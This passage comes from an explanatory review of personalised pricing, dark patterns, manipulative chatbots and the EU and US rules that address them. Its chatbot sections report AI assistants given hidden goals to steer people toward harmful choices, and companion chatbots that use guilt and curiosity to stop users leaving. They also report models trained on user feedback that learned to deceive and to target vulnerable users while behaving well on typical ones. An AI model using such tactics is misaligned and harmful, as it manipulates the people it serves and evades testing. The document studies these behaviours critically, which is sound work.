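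Shiller simulated his prices, and Netflix never charged them. The best evidence from real prices comes from Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), a study with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. ZipRecruiter usually charged $99 a month. In the experiment, it quoted prospective customers random prices from $19 to $399 and recorded who subscribed. Dubé and Misra used machine learning to relate these decisions to the information each customer had given the site about itself, calculated a price for each type of customer, and then tested the personalised prices on real customers.

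Most of the extra profit came from correcting ZipRecruiter's price, which had been too low, rather than from personalisation. A better single price would raise profit by 55 percent. Personalising prices would raise it by a further 19 percent, for a total gain of 86 percent over profit at the original price.

More than 60 percent of customers gained from personalised prices, but customers as a group were worse off because the average loss was larger than the average gain. For example, if six customers each save $10 and four each pay $30 more, most of the ten are better off but together they lose $60. Camerer's conjecture was about the total, so the experiment supports him here. Someone who cares more about customers who get little out of the market might still prefer personalised prices, and Dubé and Misra find that consumer welfare may rise under some measures that give weight to equality.

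Whether customers count as gaining from personalised prices depends heavily on the baseline. A customer whose personal price is below the most profitable single price counts as gaining, but may still pay more than the $99 ZipRecruiter charged before anyone analysed the data. A firm that learns how much its customers will pay can also hurt them by charging everyone the same higher price.

In simulations, Dubé and Misra found that giving a firm more detailed data sometimes raised consumer surplus and sometimes lowered it. A rule that lets firms use only coarse data could therefore leave customers better or worse off, depending on how coarse the data must be.

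The experiment did not test the other half of Camerer's prediction, that habitual customers lose most. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and the ones in the experiment were deciding whether to subscribe, so they had no habit of paying for the service. The experiment also covered only one firm, and competition might have changed the result if rivals had been personalising their prices too.

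### The Instacart test

A price is personalised only when the seller uses data about the individual to set it. Two people may also see different prices for the same product because the shop is assigning prices at random as a test, or because it charges more when demand is high. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* makes a similar distinction for ride-hailing. Companies like Uber and Lyft already adjust fares to balance supply and demand, and could also use each rider's history to personalise them.

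The most detailed public test of a deployed system is Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), produced with Consumer Reports and the advocacy group More Perfect Union. In September of that year, 437 volunteers added the same groceries from the same store to their Instacart baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers could use submissions from 193 of them. They found more than one price for 74 percent of the items tested. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

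Since everyone shopped at the same time, changes in demand cannot easily explain the price gaps. The researchers also compared prices by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. This fits Instacart's reply that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data. The results show no sign of personalised pricing, but they do not rule it out. The 193 people were spread over five tests, an average of fewer than 40 per test, and the researchers did not collect shopping histories for the Safeway tests.

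Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the gaps could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. The estimate is better understood as the difference between what a household would spend if it always got the high prices and what it would spend if it always got the low ones. If prices are assigned at random each time, most households will get some of both. The volunteers' screenshots can't show whether the tests raised the average bill, because they don't show what everyone would have paid without the tests.

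Random tests can still be a step toward personalised prices. ZipRecruiter's experiment also began with random prices, and the company's personalised prices came from analysing which customers had accepted the random ones. Instacart bought Eversight, the company behind its pricing software, in 2022, and has said that its tools can use age, household income and purchase history in experiments. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the software helps to work out which product categories customers are more price-sensitive about. The same method would work for finding which individual customers are more price-sensitive. Instacart also told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts, and a personal discount is a form of personalised price.

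One smaller finding is closer to exploiting a bias than any of the price gaps. Every volunteer at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., was offered a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. An original price gives shoppers a reference point that makes $4.99 look like a bargain, even though it has no bearing on the ketchup's quality. A seller could vary it to learn how much a bigger apparent discount increases sales. The researchers could not say why the figures differed.

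On December 22, 2025, Instacart said it was ending the program (Fortune, 2025). It had already told the researchers that its tests on Target's prices were over. Instacart had been copying these prices from Target's public listings and adding a charge. Target said the two companies had no business relationship.

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to provide information on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set prices. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the FTC's preliminary report found that firms supplying pricing technology could use detailed data about individuals to set different prices, and the Trump administration later shelved the investigation. This finding about the firms' capabilities does not establish how many shoppers pay a personalised price, or how much more or less they pay.

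### Will people accept it?

Camerer thought that people might come to accept a wide spread of prices if firms could justify the differences. In telephone surveys in Canada, published in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler had found that people objected to sellers taking advantage of a situation rather than to higher prices as such. For example, 82 percent of respondents called it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, but 79 percent found it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a rise in the wholesale price of lettuce.

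Another question in the surveys closely resembles personalised pricing. A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and is therefore unlikely to move, so the landlord raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. About 91 percent of respondents called this unfair. An algorithm would do the same to a habitual shopper by detecting that the customer is unlikely to leave and charging more.

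So the explanation for a price difference matters, as Camerer supposed, but some explanations are much easier to give than others. A shop can openly say that students pay less because they have less money, but it can hardly tell a customer that their coffee costs more because they never check the price. A firm that wanted to charge inattentive customers more would have to hide the reason or offer a different one.

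In a 2025 Consumer Reports survey cited by Money Digest's *Consumer Reports Investigation Says Instacart Might Be Charging You More*, 72 percent of US adults rejected dynamic, algorithmic pricing for groceries. Instacart's retreat suggests that such opposition can change what a company does, at least once the practice becomes public. But neither tests Camerer's prediction well. Instacart's shoppers did not know about the experiment, so they had no justification to accept or reject, and a single survey cannot show whether people get used to such prices over the years. To test the prediction, researchers would have to show people the same price differences repeatedly, with and without a justification.

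### Income, taste or mistake

None of this research measures whether sellers set prices according to people's biases, as opposed to their incomes or tastes. The gym and hospital studies measure habits but not prices. ZipRecruiter's experiment measures what customers would pay, but not whether they correctly judged what the service was worth to them. The Instacart volunteers recorded prices, but nobody measured the volunteers' mistakes. None of these studies would distinguish between the earlier customers A and B, who would both pay $10, but B only by mistake.

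Researchers could measure the error directly by picking a product whose full cost people often misjudge, such as a printer that needs expensive ink, and telling a random half of customers that cost before asking what they would pay. If informed customers offer $60 on average and uninformed ones $90, the mistake adds about $30 to what people will pay. Researchers could repeat the comparison for different types of customer, such as habitual and occasional buyers, and check whether the seller's algorithm charges more to the types whose offers drop most when they know the full cost. They would need to compare customers with similar incomes and similar informed offers, since a higher price might otherwise only reflect more money or a greater liking for the product. The prices would be hard to get, because the seller knows what it quoted each person but outsiders mostly have to rely on screenshots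 from volunteers.

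## Manipulative design and chatbots: experiments and law

A firm can profit from people's mistakes without changing anyone's price. It can hide the button for saying no, or use a chatbot to persuade the customer. Much of the debate since 2019 has been about these methods. The debate did not start with Camerer, since the designer Harry Brignull was already cataloguing dark patterns in 2010. None of the experiments below tests anything Camerer proposed.

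### What dark patterns do to choices

*Dark patterns in online shopping* reports that an automated search of more than 11,000 shopping sites found almost 2,000 dark patterns. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022), a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that their prevalence suggests they work but does not prove it. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested whether they work in experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to resemble the online population.

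In the first experiment, people spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and then received an offer of identity-theft protection for a monthly fee. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged anyone and explained this at the end. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on the accept button. A third group had to get through several more screens, with enforced waits and a confusingly worded question, to refuse.

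About 11 percent accepted the plan on the plain screen, 26 percent with the mild patterns and 42 percent with the aggressive ones. If 11 percent is roughly the share who wanted the plan, the design accounts for about three-quarters of the acceptances in the aggressive group. Raising the fee from $2.99 to $8.99 a month did not significantly change the acceptance rate, which would be odd if people were weighing the plan against its price.

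Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a firm that cares about its reputation might prefer the mild one. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked well, while countdown timers had little effect.

People filling in a survey may click with less care than people spending money in a shop. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) studied more ordinary behavior using a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners users saw as they browsed. Without any dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that requiring extra effort influences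 choices more than color or urgency does, although accepting cookies costs no money.

Neither team used AI to choose the design. A firm could try to learn which pattern works best on each customer, but these experiments assigned the patterns at random and do not show how much a firm would gain from such targeting.

### Chatbots that steer

A chatbot can also respond to a customer's doubts as they come up. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 233 participants to test how far this can sway people. They had participants discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant and rate their options before and after. Some decisions were financial, such as choosing a product on a budget, and others were emotional, such as dealing with low self-esteem or peer pressure.

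One group had a neutral assistant that tried to help. Another had an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. A third had an assistant with the same hidden goal and psychological tactics for achieving it. In the financial decisions, 36 percent of people with the neutral assistant shifted toward harmful options, compared with 62 percent of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal and 60 percent of those whose assistant also had tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 13 percent for the neutral assistant and about 42 percent for each of the others.

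So the tactics added nothing. People may have trusted an adviser that was secretly working against them, which is more like being misled by a dishonest salesman than being targeted by software that finds a particular person's weakness. Comparing the three groups doesn't show what an assistant gains from knowing someone's bias. The groups were also small, and nobody stood to lose real money by taking bad advice.

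Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, provide a clearer case of exploitation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and co-authors studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model play the user on six apps, exchange a few messages and then say it was leaving, and they collected 200 replies from each app. More than a third of the 1,200 replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics, such as implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, asking questions to force an answer, or carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye. One app, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

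De Freitas and co-authors then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, comparing manipulative farewells with neutral ones. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is so large partly because someone who gets a plain goodbye has little reason to write again. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people in the chat.

A chatbot that hints at a secret just as the user is leaving relies on curiosity and reluctance to be rude, and gives the user no information about whether staying is worthwhile. This makes it a better example of exploiting a weakness than the financial advice in Sabour's trial. But a few more minutes of chat is a small harm, and the experiments do not show that people spend more time on these apps over months. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, so they may not be profitable for firms.

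### When nobody chose the trick

The 1,200 replies do not show whether anyone at the companies wanted clingy goodbyes. A firm can tell its chatbot to make users feel guilty, or it can get the same result by accident when it trains the chatbot to keep people talking.

Suppose a chatbot tries two farewells. Users stay for an average of six seconds after "Bye!" and three minutes after "Wait, I was about to tell you something". If the chatbot is trained to increase time spent in the app, it will use the second farewell more often, even if no one at the firm knows that curiosity can be used as a sales technique.

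In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models could learn to target them and behave well with everyone else. Tests on typical customers would therefore be likely to miss the problem. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models on simulated sales and found that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing.

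Both studies used software in place of customers, so they show what this kind of training can produce, but not how well the tricks would work on people. They also suggest that a rule against deliberate exploitation would miss a lot of exploitation that nobody intended.

### European rules

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This ban has two large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A shop that sells only its own goods on its own website is not a platform, so the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers it instead.

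The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system seriously distorts someone's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a firm is not excused just because it didn't intend what its chatbot learned to do.

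The requirement of significant harm excludes most sales of overpriced headphones and late-night snacks. The Commission's guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and they exclude states that anybody might experience, such as loneliness, from the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. A lonely user would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind. The Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act would require companion apps open to minors, and general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency.

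On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*. According to its explanatory text, the regulation would replace the 2005 directive, keep its substance and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The ban on manipulative interfaces would cover every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine firms up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The proposal is not law, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position on it.

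Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes a blacklist of ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that the leaked draft also targeted free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. Firms profit from such trials when people mean to cancel but keep putting it off, so a ban would address present bias without mentioning it.

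For addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions, the proposal mostly requires an off switch. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point to a clarification that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A chatbot that keeps someone talking could therefore break consumer law even if it sells nothing.

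### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on dark patterns. The FTC relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices and on a 2010 law for online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the deals this law covers, in which a seller treats the customer's silence as consent to pay. The law requires the seller to state the terms clearly, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

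The FTC used this law against Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling deliberately hard. People who tried to cancel went through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, in a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime. The case involved no AI, but it shows that regulators can use existing law against a dark pattern when consumers pay money and the evidence is good.

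The FTC had also written a general "click to cancel" rule in 2024. Gym companies, marketing firms and others sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down before it could take effect (Bode, 2026, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*). The judges objected on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives. New York City then adopted its own rule. From October 1, 2026, subscriptions there must be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

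States and cities have also moved from requiring sellers to disclose personalised prices to banning them. A New York State law that took effect in November 2025 requires sellers to display a notice when an algorithm has set a price using the customer's personal data. The state legislature passed a ban in June 2026, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-November, according to Smalley (2026), *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. New York City's council passed a ban by 44 votes to 5 on November 12, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Seattle's mayor had signed a ban in October, and New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already had similar laws.

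The FTC also returned to the subject in October 2026, when it ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices. Smalley notes that lawmakers are acting even though public evidence that the practice is widespread remains limited.

### Three cases

Suppose a website charges Ana $79 for headphones that it would sell to Ben for $39. It tells her that it used her data to set the price, but not what Ben would pay. This is generally legal in the EU. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that traders must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

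The Digital Fairness Act would change little for her. It would ban personalised pricing that is reasonably likely to cause harm, but only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Customer B from the earlier example, who would pay $10 for something worth $6, would probably not be protected either, because misjudging one product's worth does not make someone legally vulnerable.

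New York State's disclosure law also permits Ana's price. Disclosure would not be a defense under New York City's ban. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) lists browsing and purchase history among the personal data covered. A seller would use these records to identify habitual shoppers, so the ban would cover Camerer's example, but only by treating a price based on habit the same as one based on income or taste. The ban exempts genuine, transparent discounts, including loyalty programs. A shop could try to raise its list price and offer personal discounts instead, and regulators would have to decide which discounts are genuine.

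**A hidden add-on fee.** A hotel advertises a room for $88 and adds a compulsory $20 "resort fee" at checkout. This is the easiest of the three cases. EU consumer law requires sellers to show the total price before the customer buys, and treats hiding important information as unfair. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the new proposal would also require clearer pricing. Since May 2025, a US FTC rule has required hotels and event ticket sellers to include compulsory fees in the advertised price.

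But if the $20 is for parking, the guest can refuse it, so the American rule does not require the hotel to include it in the advertised price. In the EU the hotel may not add parking with a pre-ticked box, but it can still advertise a cheap room and charge a lot for parking. The fees in Gabaix and Laibson's model were for avoidable extras like this, so the law deals well with compulsory fees but leaves much of the problem they described unsolved.

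**An app can time an offer to a weak moment.** Maya is trying to eat less sugar. A food-delivery app has detected that she orders dessert on nights when she works late, so it sends her a photograph of a cheesecake at 10:55 p.m. The price is normal, the cheesecake is as good as it looks, and she can dismiss the message with one tap.

Almost no law prohibits this. The interface is not deceptive, and buying a cheesecake is not significant harm under the AI Act. The Act also covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, which do not include tiredness. New York City's ban does not apply because Maya pays the same price as everybody else. The FTC can act against an unfair practice only if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and Maya could have ignored the message. The EU's 14-day right to cancel most online purchases does not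 cover fresh food.

The Digital Fairness Act might do slightly more. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would recognise vulnerability that comes from a "specific misfortune or circumstance", but only one grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. This could protect someone who has just been bereaved, but probably not someone who has worked late. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the Act's article on advertising does not contain one.

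The answer depends on the stakes. If a betting app used the same method on someone with a gambling disorder, the harm could be significant and the AI Act might well apply. Price can also change the answer. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower's account of a ride-hailing app that charged people more when their phone batteries were low. The ban would cover this practice, although a rider who pays extra to get home before the phone dies may not be making a mistake.

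Maya's case is the closest of the three to exploiting present bias, and it is the one the law covers least.

### Should the rules be broader?

A rule broad enough to protect Maya could also stop an app from reminding her at 10:55 p.m. that she wanted to go to bed, because the reminder uses the same data and prediction as the message the rule is meant to block. Broad bans on personalised prices have a similar drawback, since more than 60 percent of customers in the ZipRecruiter experiment gained from such prices. Uber was among the companies that argued against New York City's ban (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*).

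Manipulation is also hard to define. "Leaving already?" might be a guilt trip from a companion app but ordinary politeness from a hotel receptionist. A firm that cannot tell in advance whether a feature counts as manipulative may drop harmless features as well as harmful ones. CIPL (2026), a think tank that works with companies on data policy, argues that new EU rules based on categories of vulnerability, such as age or health, would overlap with existing law and create legal uncertainty. Firms would also face compliance costs, and the Digital Fairness Act would give them only 12 months to redesign their interfaces.

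Supporters of broader rules reply that uncertainty is a reason to be specific. A firm does not need a theory of manipulation to know whether it sends fake notifications. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, values the blacklist because it sets clear boundaries, and she thinks years of case-by-case assessment under the old rules have protected people poorly. This is a good answer for practices that can be listed, but it does not help much with Maya, because nothing is wrong with the message itself and what matters is why it arrived at 10:55.

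Supporters also point to the cost of doing nothing. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm. The second figure is larger partly because it includes the value of people's lost time, so the two are not directly comparable, and neither separates the harm caused by AI from other harm.

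The dispute over addictive features is mostly about whether firms should have to switch them off by default for everyone. The Commission considered this requirement but rejected it, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will end up like cookie banners. The experiment by Farronato and colleagues gives some support to that fear, since it suggests that firms could reduce use of the switch by putting it behind an extra click. But the proposal forbids designs that undermine its rules, so much would depend on how strictly regulators enforced that ban.

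Having autoplay off by default does better under asymmetric paternalism. Users who like autoplay could get it back with one tap, and those who keep watching until two in the morning would no longer have to find the switch when they least want to use it. Among users, the change would mainly hurt people who would have enjoyed autoplay but never got round to turning it on.
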